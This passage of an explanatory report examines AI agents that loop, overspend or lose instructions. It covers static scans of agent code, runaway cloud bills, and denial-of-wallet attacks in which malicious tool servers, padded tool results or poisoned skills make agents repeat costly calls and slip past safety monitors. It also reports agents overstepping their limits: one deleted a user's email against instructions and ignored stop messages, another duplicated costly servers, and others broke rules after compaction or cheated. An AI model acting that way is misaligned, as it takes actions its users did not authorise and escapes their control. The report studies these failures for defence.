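The host could instead limit the number of attempts, or set one limit on calls for the customer's whole request. Three attempts of ten calls each would allow at most 30 calls. But limits at different levels multiply. If the host could also send each failing call up to five times, those 30 calls could become 150 requests to the shop's systems.

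A loop's exit can also be in the wrong place. In the public code of the Bisheng project, the host keeps calling a Moonshot model as long as the model's answers include web search calls. The code has a break command, but it exits only the inner loop, which goes through the tool calls in one answer. The outer loop, which calls the model, continues.

Code can also look unbounded when it isn't, because an agent may stop even if its configuration has no explicit stopping step. *λ_A* (2026), which develops a mathematical language for describing agents, examined 663 agent configurations from GitHub and identified six mechanisms that can end a run in such cases, including a cap on iterations, rules in the framework's code, and a stop phrase that the host looks for in the model's output. The stop phrase is a weak safeguard because the model has to write it, and Hou and colleagues don't count an exit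 as a limit if it depends on the model's output.

### Searching 6,549 projects

To find unbounded loops, Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that analyses an agent's code without running it. It translates code written for eight frameworks into a common description of model calls, tool calls, loops, limits and changes to the history. It then builds a graph that links each action to the actions that can follow it. The graph includes links that don't appear in the developer's code, such as those created when a framework passes control from one agent to another.

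IAL-Scan then looks for loops in the graph, where an action can lead back to itself. It keeps loops in which each pass can cost money or lengthen the history, and discards harmless ones, such as code that reads search results page by page. For each remaining loop, it identifies what controls whether the loop continues and checks whether any limit applies. Finally, a language model (GPT-5.5 by default) reads the relevant code and can dismiss suspected failures but not add new ones.

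The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, excluding tutorials and the frameworks themselves. It produced 74 reports. Two of the researchers read the code for each one and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. In the six false alarms, the loop was real, but an indirect limit bounded it, such as a framework's default cap of three iterations.

| What repeats without an effective limit | Failures | Projects |
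|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected answer | 17 | 10 |
| Rounds of tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 | 13 |
| A cycle in a predefined workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that send execution back to the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

Retries cause the most failures, but conversations between agents affect the most projects. In LiteRAG, a typical retry failure, the planner keeps asking a model for a plan until it gets one that the program can read and accept. The code ignores the errors, so a model that keeps making the same formatting mistake keeps receiving the same request. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested agents with access to email, files and the chat service Discord, and found that they were prone to looping conversations that used up resources.

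The researchers judged that 65 of the 68 failures could run up large model bills for the owner, 19 could fill the context window, and 5 could exhaust an outside tool's rate limit.

Hou and colleagues also reran IAL-Scan with one part removed at a time on the 264 projects where the full version had found at least one suspicious loop.

| Version of IAL-Scan | Reports | Confirmed failures | False alarms |
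|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| Without its knowledge of frameworks | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| Without the filter for harmless loops | 103 | 62 | 41 |
| Without the requirement that the loop involve agent activity | 87 | 62 | 25 |
| Without the check for limits | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Without the language model's review | 340 | 68 | 272 |

Framework knowledge and the language model's review both clearly prevent many false alarms. The check for limits seems to matter surprisingly little, even though it implements the paper's main idea. One likely reason is that the language model also looks for limits when it reviews the code, so its review can replace much of the check.

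The small losses of confirmed failures may be due to chance, since three runs of the complete version found 68, 64 and 60 of the failures. The count varied because the language model dismissed different suspects each time. Switching to a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, made a larger difference, as IAL-Scan then made 136 reports but found only 41 of the 68 failures. The figure of 272 false alarms is also uncertain, because the paper describes manual checks of the 74 reports but not of the 266 suspects that GPT-5.5 dismissed, some of which could be real failures.

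### What the 68 failures leave unknown

IAL-Scan was right in 68 of its 74 reports, a precision of 91.9%. Precision doesn't measure how many failures a tool misses, so the researchers also had OpenAI's coding agent Codex search the same 264 projects and had GPT-5.5 read their files one at a time. The researchers checked the extra alerts and found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed.

The count of seven misses is a minimum, because Codex ran out of time or hit an error in 75 of the projects and GPT-5.5 read only part of the code. Nobody searched the other 6,285 projects for misses, since the comparison included only projects where IAL-Scan had already found something suspicious. IAL-Scan would most easily overlook agents with unusual, home-made loops.

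The study also does not measure how often agents get stuck in operation. The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those examined, but the reviewers confirmed only that the code allows an unbounded loop, not that one had ever occurred. NVIDIA's assistant might go a year without two empty answers in a row, while a single flawed agent with a million users could get stuck every day.

### Varied calls without progress

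IAL-Scan also cannot detect an agent that keeps calling tools without making progress. An agent looking for a hotel might search under ten different phrasings, open the same few pages in a new order and learn nothing. It runs the same code as an agent that finds the hotel, and each call can differ from the one before. Hou and colleagues exclude such cases because only the meaning of the calls reveals them.

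*CARE-PO* (2026) traces one such run, in which a 9-billion-parameter model (small by current standards) attempted a question from GAIA, a test for general assistants. Only 5 of its 20 calls advanced the task. The paper classes the other 15 as redundant, a category that includes irrelevant searches and calls that fetch information the agent already has. The agent reached its call limit without answering.

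Progress is hard to measure automatically, so most studies count repetition instead. They have to allow for useful repetition, such as rerunning a test after changing the code. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, exempts such reruns, deliberate batch work, and commands whose results change over time. It counts near-identical calls separately from cycles in which an agent alternates between two calls, because comparing each call only with the previous one would miss the cycles.

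*TIDE* (2026) measures an agent's loop ratio, the share of its actions in a run that repeat a cycle it has already completed. Suppose that in a run of 20 actions, an agent takes four steps that bring it back to where it started, then repeats the cycle twice. Only the eight repeated steps count, because the agent might have learned something the first time, so the loop ratio is 8/20, or 40%.

Repetition is common even when defined strictly. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted only runs in which an agent called the same tool with identical arguments at least three times in a row. This happened in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's.

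*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) looked for cases where an agent took the same action in the same situation at least three times, even if it did other things in between. An agent did this in 44 of 134 tasks in ALFWorld (simulated housework), 64 of 100 in the MapReader test and 51 of 100 in a cooking test. The agent's model had chosen the right tool in all 200 cases of a separate test that required only one choice, so choosing well once evidently doesn't prevent an agent from going in circles over a whole task.

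Of the 159 tasks in which the agent repeated itself, 135 failed. Repetition may have caused some of these failures by using up the available steps, but a hard task can also make an agent both repeat itself and fail. The other 24 tasks succeeded, and a host that ended every run at the first such repetition could have stopped them before they did.

Models don't reliably notice the problem either. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) took runs in which web-browsing agents had kept repeating an invalid action and tested what models would do next. In the most extreme cases, the agent had already made the same mistake six times. Some models repeated the action again, and their reasoning showed no sign that they had noticed the mistake.

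### Two runaway bills

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company Mandiant, describes an accounting agent that ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in under an hour with no attacker involved. Churchill (2026) summarises the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial services company had given the agent access to its billing databases so it could resolve ledger anomalies. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid API calls and disrupting live transactions.

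These figures work out to more than four calls a second at roughly $3.30 each. An agent that waited for each answer could hardly work that fast, so many calls probably ran at the same time. The calls were also unusually expensive, since $3.30 would buy about 400,000 uncached input tokens from Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who checked the bill once a day would have discovered the spending hours too late.

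When an agent repeats a call that creates something, it can create duplicates. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which somebody gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist computer network. The agent decided it needed five large servers with 48 processors each, plus supporting services. It then repeatedly applied the template that set them up, which duplicated the whole system.

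The owner noticed a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to their card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes how members of the network misled the agent and deliberately wasted its outgoing traffic, which may have added to the bill. InfoQ still attributes the oversized servers and the duplicates to the agent's own decisions.

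A duplicated server keeps costing money until somebody removes it, whereas a repeated lookup adds no further cost once the run ends. The shop's refund service rejects a second refund for the same order, so repeating the call does no further harm. The agent on DN42 had no equivalent check to stop it from creating another copy of its servers.

Some work can continue after the agent has finished. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* readily started background processes with no end condition in response to harmless requests. Capping the agent's calls does not stop such a process, so the host would have to give it its own time limit or shut it down when the run ends.

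## How do attackers exhaust an agent's budget on purpose?

The accounting agent that spent about $50,000 in under an hour was reacting to a corrupted value in a database. An attacker who can cause similar repetition can make the victim pay for needless computation. Security researchers call an attack with this aim denial of wallet.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues explain that the term "denial of wallet" comes from serverless computing, a type of cloud service that charges customers for the work it does. An attacker can send such a service many cheap requests and leave the customer to pay for them. Agents have the same weakness when their owners pay by the token. The bill keeps growing unless the owner has set a spending limit, in which case the attack can use up the budget and stop the agent from serving anyone else.

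By October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its counterparts in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had published guidance on managing token use. The guidance describes attackers who send complex or looping queries to use up an organisation's tokens, according to *AI代理人引發安全擔憂 國際網路安全局發布Token消耗指南* (吳, 2026).

### Three quantities an attacker can raise

Each model call in a run costs its input tokens times the input price plus its output tokens times the output price, and the cost of the run is the total for all its calls. An attacker can therefore raise the cost by increasing the input that the host keeps for each call, the output that the model writes in each call, or the number of calls.

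The effects differ greatly in size. Suppose a run has ten model calls and starts with 5,000 tokens of text. The model writes 500 tokens per call, each tool result adds 1,500, and the host keeps both in the history. The table multiplies one quantity at a time by ten and uses the earlier Claude Fable 5.2 prices.

| What the attacker multiplies by ten | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|
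| Nothing | $1.32 | $0.45 |
| Size of each tool result | $6.18 | $1.77 |
| Model's output in each call | $4.74 | $2.69 |
| Number of calls | $85.20 | $6.07 |

Extra calls cost the most because each one resends a longer history. Large tool results cost more than long outputs without caching but less with it, because the provider then discounts repeated input but charges full price for everything the model writes.

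### From one long answer to many calls

Early attacks tried to make a model write one very long answer. Operators normally limit the length of an answer, which also limits the damage. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set a limit of 16,384 tokens and reproduced Overthink, a 2025 attack that gives the model decoy problems to reason about before it answers. Across six models and two sets of tasks, Overthink's average output never exceeded 13,053 tokens.

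An agent gets a new token allowance every time the host calls the model. If each answer can have at most *M* tokens, *n* answers can have up to *nM* in total. With a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, six answers could contain 98,304 tokens.

In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) used injected instructions to make agents repeat actions until they reached their step limit. Agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 15.3% of tasks without the attack and 59.4% with it. Under attack, GPT-4 agents failed 32.1% of tasks and Claude 2 agents failed 88.1%. The researchers wanted to make the agents useless, so they measured failures, not cost. But a user whose task fails has a reason to investigate, so this is a poor way to run up a bill unnoticed.

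### A tool server that delays the right answer

The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* lets the agent finish its task. The attacker controls an MCP server that the agent uses for a legitimate purpose. When the agent calls the server's tool, the server returns a message that the work is still in progress and another call is needed. It also requires the model to include a long piece of useless text in every call. After several rounds, the server returns the result that a normal server would have returned immediately.

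Zhou and colleagues changed only text the model reads, such as the server's progress messages and the descriptions of a tool's arguments. They did not change the tool's name or function.

Tests of the attack covered 464 tasks from two benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL. Average output under attack ranged from 57,255 to 90,298 tokens per task, depending on the model and benchmark. The largest proportional increase was for Mistral Large on BFCL, from 87 tokens to 57,255, or 658 times as many. At Fable 5.2's output price, that would raise the output cost per task from a third of a cent to $2.29.

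Most answers were still correct under attack. On ToolBench, Llama 3.3 70B completed 98.1% of tasks without the attack, and 96.2% of attacked runs both produced the right answer and showed the long, repeated calls. The gap between these two rates was larger for the other models, up to 19 percentage points. This gap can overstate how many answers the attack spoiled, because a run in which the agent answered correctly without making the long, repeated calls also counts as an unsuccessful attack.

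The attack also affected other users of the same computers. A model server caches its work on current texts in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs). The attack raised peak use of this cache from typically below 1% to 35–74%, and ordinary tasks running at the same time slowed to about half their normal speed. The attack would therefore also harm an owner who runs the model on private hardware and pays no token bill.

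These tests used an emulator with imitation tools, and each task needed only one tool. An agent in normal use might find another way to get the answer.

### Inflated results that stay in the history

Zhang, Xia and colleagues studied an attacker who controls what an approved tool returns. In the basic attack, each result looks relevant but contains padding and encourages the agent to request more. The host keeps the padding and resends it with every later call. Other versions vary the padding, start small and grow, spread the requests over several tools, or ask the model for long written analyses.

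The main experiment had 243 runs, including ordinary ones, across six model families. In the most extreme run, the session's total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call.

The results varied widely between models. With the basic attack, the median was about 4,337 times the first input for Mistral Large but only 39.8 times for Llama 3.3 70B, slightly below the 42.3 times for Llama's ordinary runs. All nine of Llama's attacked runs ended within two turns, so the padding had little time to accumulate. An attack that began with small results kept Llama running longer and had a median of 113 times the first input.

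At list prices, the most expensive attacked session cost $3.404, and the most expensive ordinary session cost $0.025. Of the 69 attacked sessions with a price, 51 cost more than $0.10. But the comparison exaggerates the attack's effect because the ordinary sessions had a different task and only nine of them had a price. These costs also include every input token at full price, so caching would have reduced the real bills.

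A smaller test provides a fairer comparison. On each of two providers, Groq and Mistral, the researchers ran a workflow with four turns and four tool calls five times under attack and five times normally. All 20 runs succeeded. The costs in this test do include the discount for cached input.

| Attack | Cost relative to an ordinary run, Groq | Cost relative to an ordinary run, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
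| Steady padding | 1.25 times | 1.31 times |
| Padding that grows on a schedule | 1.19 times | 1.24 times |
| Small results first, large ones later | 0.88 times | 1.00 times |

Four turns were probably too few for the last attack to work, because they left few later calls in which the host would resend the large results. The test also fixed the number of calls, which can have the largest effect on cost. The multiplier can reach the thousands only if the agent keeps making calls. Across 24 combinations of model and attack in the main experiment, the multiplier rose with the average number of turns (correlation 0.79).

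### Poisoned skills

Attackers can also hide the extra work in a skill, which is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a user installs to teach an agent a task. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2026) tested this with real billing on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The skill fetched BBC headlines, but it first made the agent complete a needless verification procedure, much like the delays in *Beyond Max Tokens*.

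An ordinary request used about 28,000 tokens of context. Two versions of the attack that still delivered the headlines used about 125,000 and 190,000 tokens. Dong and colleagues report these as increases of about six and seven times, but 125,000 is about 4.5 times 28,000.

After making two mistakes in the long text that the skill required, the agent reduced the cost by writing a one-line program to generate the text and reusing its output. The emulator in *Beyond Max Tokens* gave agents no tools to do this. That probably explains part of the difference between seven times and 658 times, but Dong and colleagues also demanded less text in fewer rounds.

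A more demanding version of the skill used the most tokens, even though the agent could not complete its procedure. The agent decided that the skill was faulty, then tried the ordinary skill, searched the web and restarted services. After more than 11 minutes and about 249,000 tokens, it still had no correct answer. A study that counts only attacks in which the agent answers correctly would miss this one. The paper seems to describe a single run of each version, so the figures are better read as examples than as averages.

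A skill can also raise costs without causing extra calls. OpenClaw puts the instructions of every enabled skill into every model input, even those the agent doesn't use. An extra 10,000 tokens of instructions would add 400,000 input tokens to a run of 40 calls. Dong and colleagues pointed out this risk but didn't measure it.

*SkillBloat* (2026) extends the idea to coding agents, using a language model to rewrite real skills and keep the most wasteful versions. Across four combinations of agent and model, the "best" increase in tokens averaged between 5.42 and 10.15 times, and the highest for any single task was 75.86 times. With OpenAI's Codex and GPT-5.5, the cost of one very simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41. These figures describe attacks selected for their effect, so an untested malicious skill would probably waste fewer tokens.

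### Attacks that need only text

An attacker who can't control a tool or get a skill installed may still be able to influence the text of a request. In *Sponge Tool Attack*, Li and Wang (2026) used one model to reword requests sent to another. The reworded requests keep roughly the same meaning and contain no instruction to repeat anything, but they lead the agent to take a longer route to the answer.

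Across six models, the attack added an average of 0.9 to 3.6 tool calls per task. In tests with two of the models, accuracy changed little, ranging from 0.9 percentage points higher to 2.6 lower. Some runs were much longer than the averages suggest. When agents were limited to 15 tool calls, the attack increased the share of tasks that reached the limit by 4 to 27 percentage points. Li and Wang didn't calculate how much the extra calls cost, and a web search or a call to another model can cost far more than a calculation.

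Exhausting an agent's budget on purpose makes sense only if someone other than the attacker pays for the request. A shop's support agent is a good target because customers write the messages and the shop pays for the tokens. If users pay for their own tokens, the attacker has to alter another person's request before the agent receives it.

Attackers have less control over an agent when they put instructions in an email or document than when they put them in the request itself. In Zhang, Tan and colleagues' tests, the looping attack worked on an email agent 90% of the time when it was in the user's request and 20% when it was in an email. For an agent that analysed data files, the rates were 85% and 0%. The researchers suspect that the email agent paid more attention to written instructions because its job was to understand messages. They used simple injections against models that are now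 old, so these rates are weak evidence of how today's agents would respond to a skilled attacker.

### Why the multipliers cannot be ranked

The headline figures for the attacks in *Persistent Billable State* (14,293 times) and *Beyond Max Tokens* (658 times) can't be compared directly because the studies measure different things.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Reported effect | What the figure compares |
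|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | A tool server | 66 to 658 times | Output tokens with and without the attack |
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues, main experiment | An approved tool's results | Up to 14,293 times | All input in a session and the first input of the same session |
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues, four-turn test | An approved tool's results | 0.88 to 1.31 times | Cost with and without the attack |
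| Dong and colleagues | An installed skill | About 6 to 9 times | Total context with and without the attack |
| *SkillBloat* | An installed skill | Up to 75.86 times | Total tokens with and without the attack |
| Li and Wang | The wording of a request | 0.9 to 3.6 more calls | Tool calls with and without the attack |
| Zhang, Tan and colleagues | A request, or text the agent reads | 15.3% to 59.4% | Share of tasks that fail without and with the attack |

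The 14,293 multiplier compares the total tokens a session processes with the tokens in its first input, so any long session will have a high multiplier. For five of the six model families, the median for ordinary runs was between 24 and 55. The 40-call run in the earlier example involved no attacker, but it processed 1,760,000 tokens after a first input of 5,000, a multiplier of 352. If the first input were only 500 tokens, the same run would process fewer tokens in total but have a multiplier of 3,160.

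Zhou and colleagues' multiplier depends on how much a model normally writes. Under attack, Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens per ToolBench task, far more than the 57,255 that Mistral Large wrote on BFCL. But Seed-32B had the smaller multiplier, 66, because it wrote 1,298 tokens without the attack, compared with 87 for Mistral Large. At the same price per token, the attack on Seed-32B would cost the victim more.

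A single run can have several multipliers, depending on what is measured. In the *Clawdrain* run that used 190,000 tokens of context, the context was about seven times the normal amount, but output rose to about 33 times the normal amount, from about 425 tokens to 14,000. The multipliers also depend on the experimenters' settings. Zhou and colleagues planned their attack around six tool calls, and a plan with twelve might have roughly doubled the output.

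Ranking the attacks would require measuring how much extra money each one costs the victim on the same task, with the same model, limits and caching. It would also require knowing how much time and money the attacker spends, since an attack that takes days to prepare may not be worthwhile if it wastes only a few dollars. The four-turn test meets some of these conditions, but it uses a fixed number of calls, so it can't show how long an attack can keep an agent working.

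### Why a correct answer hides the attack

Most users judge an agent by its answer, so they have little reason to check the steps if an attack leaves the answer correct. Zhou and colleagues tested whether automatic monitors would catch the waste. They asked the model to judge whether its own behaviour looked suspicious, and they gave the full record of each run to two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3. Each method flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

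The safety models screen for dangerous content, and a request to continue a procedure isn't dangerous. They often flagged Overthink, probably because its decoy problems were unrelated to the user's task. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the useless text appears to be a required part of using the tool.

Another filter flagged text that was unusually hard for a language model to predict, which can be a sign of an attack. Its threshold was set by the least predictable descriptions of benign tools, and the malicious server's text was easier to predict than those, so the filter missed it. A permission check would not help either, since the agent calls an approved tool for a legitimate task.

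Dong and colleagues object that even when the agent answers correctly, an attentive user of a chat app that displays every tool call would notice the repeated calls and long blocks of text. OpenClaw's terminal interface displays only short progress messages, and the malicious skill can tell the agent what to write in them. When OpenClaw runs a skill on a schedule, it may display nothing. Dong and colleagues cite reports from OpenClaw users of misconfigured automations that used 5.7 million tokens overnight with no attacker involved.

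### Attacks outside the laboratory

There seems to be no well-documented case of a denial-of-wallet attack on an agent in normal use. All the figures above come from researchers who attacked their own test systems, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues say they do not estimate how common such attacks are. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the attacks are rare, because a victim may see only a large bill, which an accidental loop could also explain.

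The closest known case is the agent that tried to scan the DN42 network, whose members deliberately wasted the agent's traffic. But the agent's own choice of servers probably added much more to the bill than they did.

The techniques that a denial-of-wallet attack needs are already in use for other purposes. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, reports indirect prompt injections on real websites. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes an attacker who used a Morse code message on the social network X to trick two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring cryptocurrency worth between $150,000 and $200,000. This was theft through tool misuse rather than a denial-of-wallet attack, because the harm came from an unauthorised transfer and not from needless computation.

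Denial of wallet may be harder to find than theft partly because an attacker gains nothing directly from wasting a company's tokens, while a thief keeps the stolen money. A competitor or a blackmailer might still have a motive, and attackers would have a stronger incentive if they could use the computation themselves. Zhang, Xia and colleagues cite an experimental attack called LeechHijack, in which a malicious MCP tool makes the victim's agent do unauthorised work alongside its real task.

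## What happens when an agent runs out of memory or machine capacity?

An agent can run out of space long before it has spent much money. "Memory" can mean four different things here, and each fills up for different reasons.

| Kind of memory | What fills it | What fails first | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The history of the current run | The model overlooks or loses earlier text | The user of that run |
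| GPU cache | The histories of all the conversations a model server is handling | Answers slow down and new requests wait | Everyone who shares the server |
| Long-term store | Notes saved in earlier runs | Searches return outdated or conflicting notes | Later users of the same store |
| Working memory and disk of the machine that runs the tools | Programs, downloads and logs | A program crashes or cannot save a file | Everyone whose agent runs on that machine |

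### A full context window

Each tool result the host keeps takes up room in the context window and adds to the bill. When an input exceeds the window's limit, the model's provider typically rejects it with an error. A host that cannot handle the error has to end the run, perhaps with the job half done.

The host can avoid the error by dropping the oldest text, which is called truncation. But that text often includes the user's request and any conditions attached to it. Truncation can also remove tool results, and *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) found that agents with smaller context windows repeated tool calls to recover them.

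Most coding agents use compaction instead, and the model usually writes the summary that replaces the history. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that compaction usually happens when the context window is 90% to 95% full. According to its documentation, OpenClaw compacts near the limit, or after an overflow error, and then tries again.

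A host can also replace old tool results with short placeholders and keep the user's messages unchanged. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test on software repairs in which agents using this method solved as many tasks as agents using summaries, at lower cost.

### Accuracy falls before the window is full

Zeng and colleagues gave agents 15 kinds of office task, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. They kept each request the same but increased its source material from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96.0% to 14.7%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 72.0% to 21.3%.

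The largest tasks exceeded Opus 4.5's context window of 200,000 tokens, so truncation explains part of its decline. It cannot explain the decline of Gemini 3 Flash, which had room for about a million tokens and still fell from 64.0% to 17.3%. Larger course websites also have more exams to collect, so the agents had more work to do as well as more text to read. Most agents also searched too little as the tasks grew, and their number of tool calls levelled off beyond 96,000 tokens although there was more to find.

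Those models date from late 2025, but newer ones have the same weakness. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. All three became less accurate as inputs grew, and did worst when the relevant sentence was near the middle. On one benchmark, Jev was 93.5% accurate on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but only 74.5% accurate at around 20,000.

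Long inputs can also lead models to make things up. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Every model was less accurate at the longer length, and most fabricated more answers about things the documents did not contain. An agent can put a fabricated answer straight into a tool call.

Contradictory text may reduce accuracy more than length does. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), four of five models stayed at least 97% accurate when the researchers added up to 4,000 tokens of neutral filler, but a few sentences that contradicted the evidence removed most of the accuracy. The models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less affected. If the result also holds for larger models, an agent's history is a difficult input because it often contains old versions of files and the results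 of failed attempts.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to review an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue's instruction included the words "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted from Yue's posts in Willison, 2026), but the agent began deleting email anyway.

A screenshot shows the agent running commands to clear out everything older than 15 February except messages on a keep list. Yue sent three messages telling it to stop, but it carried on. Yue couldn't stop it by phone, so Yue ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports the loss of hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that the agent attempted to delete emails, which is a weaker claim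 than Yue's.

PC Gamer quotes another user who said that the single word "stop" would have ended the task. Yue's messages all contained other words, so if that user was right, the host may have treated them as ordinary text for the model instead of as a command to halt.

Yue blamed compaction. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait. Yue was not completely sure of this. Before the incident, Yue had removed all the instructions to "be proactive" found in the agent's files, but wrote afterwards that one might have remained. Yue's first-hand account is therefore stronger evidence that the deletion happened than of what caused it.

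In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could have this effect. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a similar inbox and the same instruction to wait. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the host compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted email without approval afterwards.

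The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). This difference supports Yue's explanation, but the sessions provide less evidence than 100 independent trials would because they came from 20 random starting points, each continued with five different messages.

Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, but didn't prevent them all. This may be partly because a summary can also change the task. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary changed a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional email and spam.

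In these cases, resource overload led to tool misuse. The agent always had permission to delete email, and its only instruction to wait was a sentence in its history. If the host had blocked every deletion until it recorded the user's approval, the inbox would have been protected even if the agent lost that instruction.

### How many instructions compaction loses

Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 different standing instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the compaction methods they tested kept only 17% of them. The methods kept more instructions when histories were shorter, and some kept about 90% at 10,000 tokens. The summaries stayed about the same length however long the history was, so summaries of longer histories had to leave out a larger share of the text.

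Salle and colleagues found a much higher rate. In 44 real coding sessions, the next summary kept 81% of the 269 requirements users had stated. But that figure includes descriptions of the product, which summaries rarely lose.

| Type of requirement | Share lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| Features the product should have | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What the agent should leave alone | 36.8% |

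Wang and colleagues studied only instructions that an agent could forget and still finish the task. It is therefore fairest to compare their 17% with the roughly 64% of working instructions and prohibitions that survived in the real sessions. Part of the remaining gap probably exists because Wang and colleagues built many of their histories by joining unrelated sessions, then inserted instructions that had little to do with the work. They also relied mainly on smaller models to write the summaries.

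Losses accumulate when the host compacts repeatedly, because each new summary builds on the last. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules, which banned copying the original, using the internet and submitting unoriginal work. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the host had explicitly instructed the model to preserve such constraints. The average number of missing rules ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

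Even so, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on long tasks whether the host compacted the history early or late. They had saved their work in files and could reread it, but the rules existed only in the history. A test that scores only the finished work can therefore completely miss the loss of the rules. Some agents cheated in these runs, but they started before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain why they began.

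*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence that losing rules changes what agents do. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that conflicted with it. They never broke the rule while it was in view, but did so in 30% of trials after compaction. Models given no rule took the prohibited action in 47% of trials. A separate check on five of the models found no violations when the compaction summary kept the rule and a 38% violation rate when it did not.

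The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used summaries by a DeepSeek model. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but the gap is large. Chen's summaries were also very short, and violations across the models fell from 28% to 7% as the summary limit rose from 15 words to 300. The headline rate therefore probably overstates the danger for hosts that allow longer summaries.

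Chen recommends keeping rules out of the summary, as do Wang and colleagues. Chen's host copied the rule unchanged into the input after each compaction, which added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. Agents still completed 99% of the actions that the rules allowed. Wang and colleagues used a model to find the instructions in the history, and more than 90% then survived. Both methods require recognising a rule first, which is harder if the user only implied it.

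### How long conversations fill a GPU

The GPU cache holds intermediate results, known as keys and values, for every token in a conversation. In a standard design, each token takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

The 2 is there because the server stores both a key and a value. The model that Wang and colleagues used, gpt-oss-120b, has 36 layers, but half of them keep only the latest 128 tokens. The other 18 keep the whole conversation. Each has 8 key-value heads of 64 numbers, and a number normally takes 2 bytes. Every additional token therefore needs

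2 × 18 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 36,864 bytes.

A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up about 3.7 GB of memory. If the server has 15 GB left after loading the model, it can hold four such conversations, or about 50 conversations of 8,000 tokens. An agent with a long history can therefore take the place of a dozen ordinary chats, even when it produces only a short tool call.

Other designs need far more memory per token. The same calculation for the older Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 full layers and 128 numbers per head, gives 327,680 bytes per token. One conversation of 100,000 tokens would need about 33 GB, more than twice the space available in this example.

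When the cache is full, the server can make new requests wait, or it can discard one conversation's results and recompute them later. No instructions are lost, because the text still exists, but the delay affects everyone on the server. When Zhou and colleagues attacked one agent, other users' tasks slowed down.

Compaction also frees GPU memory. If a summary reduces 100,000 tokens to 5,000, the server gets back 95% of the space they used. This gives whoever pays for the hardware a reason to compact sooner and more often, although each extra compaction could lose a rule.

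### Notes that outlive the run

Some agents save notes for later runs. OpenClaw, for example, reminds the agent to save important notes to files before each compaction. Text takes up little disk space, so the search for relevant notes usually fails before the disk fills up.

Suppose the shop's support agent notes in March that the shop refunds return postage, and the shop ends that policy in June. If the agent can only add notes, a search for "postage" may return both versions, and the model has to work out which is current. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that add-only stores did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, and that withdrawing the contradicted notes preserved accuracy.

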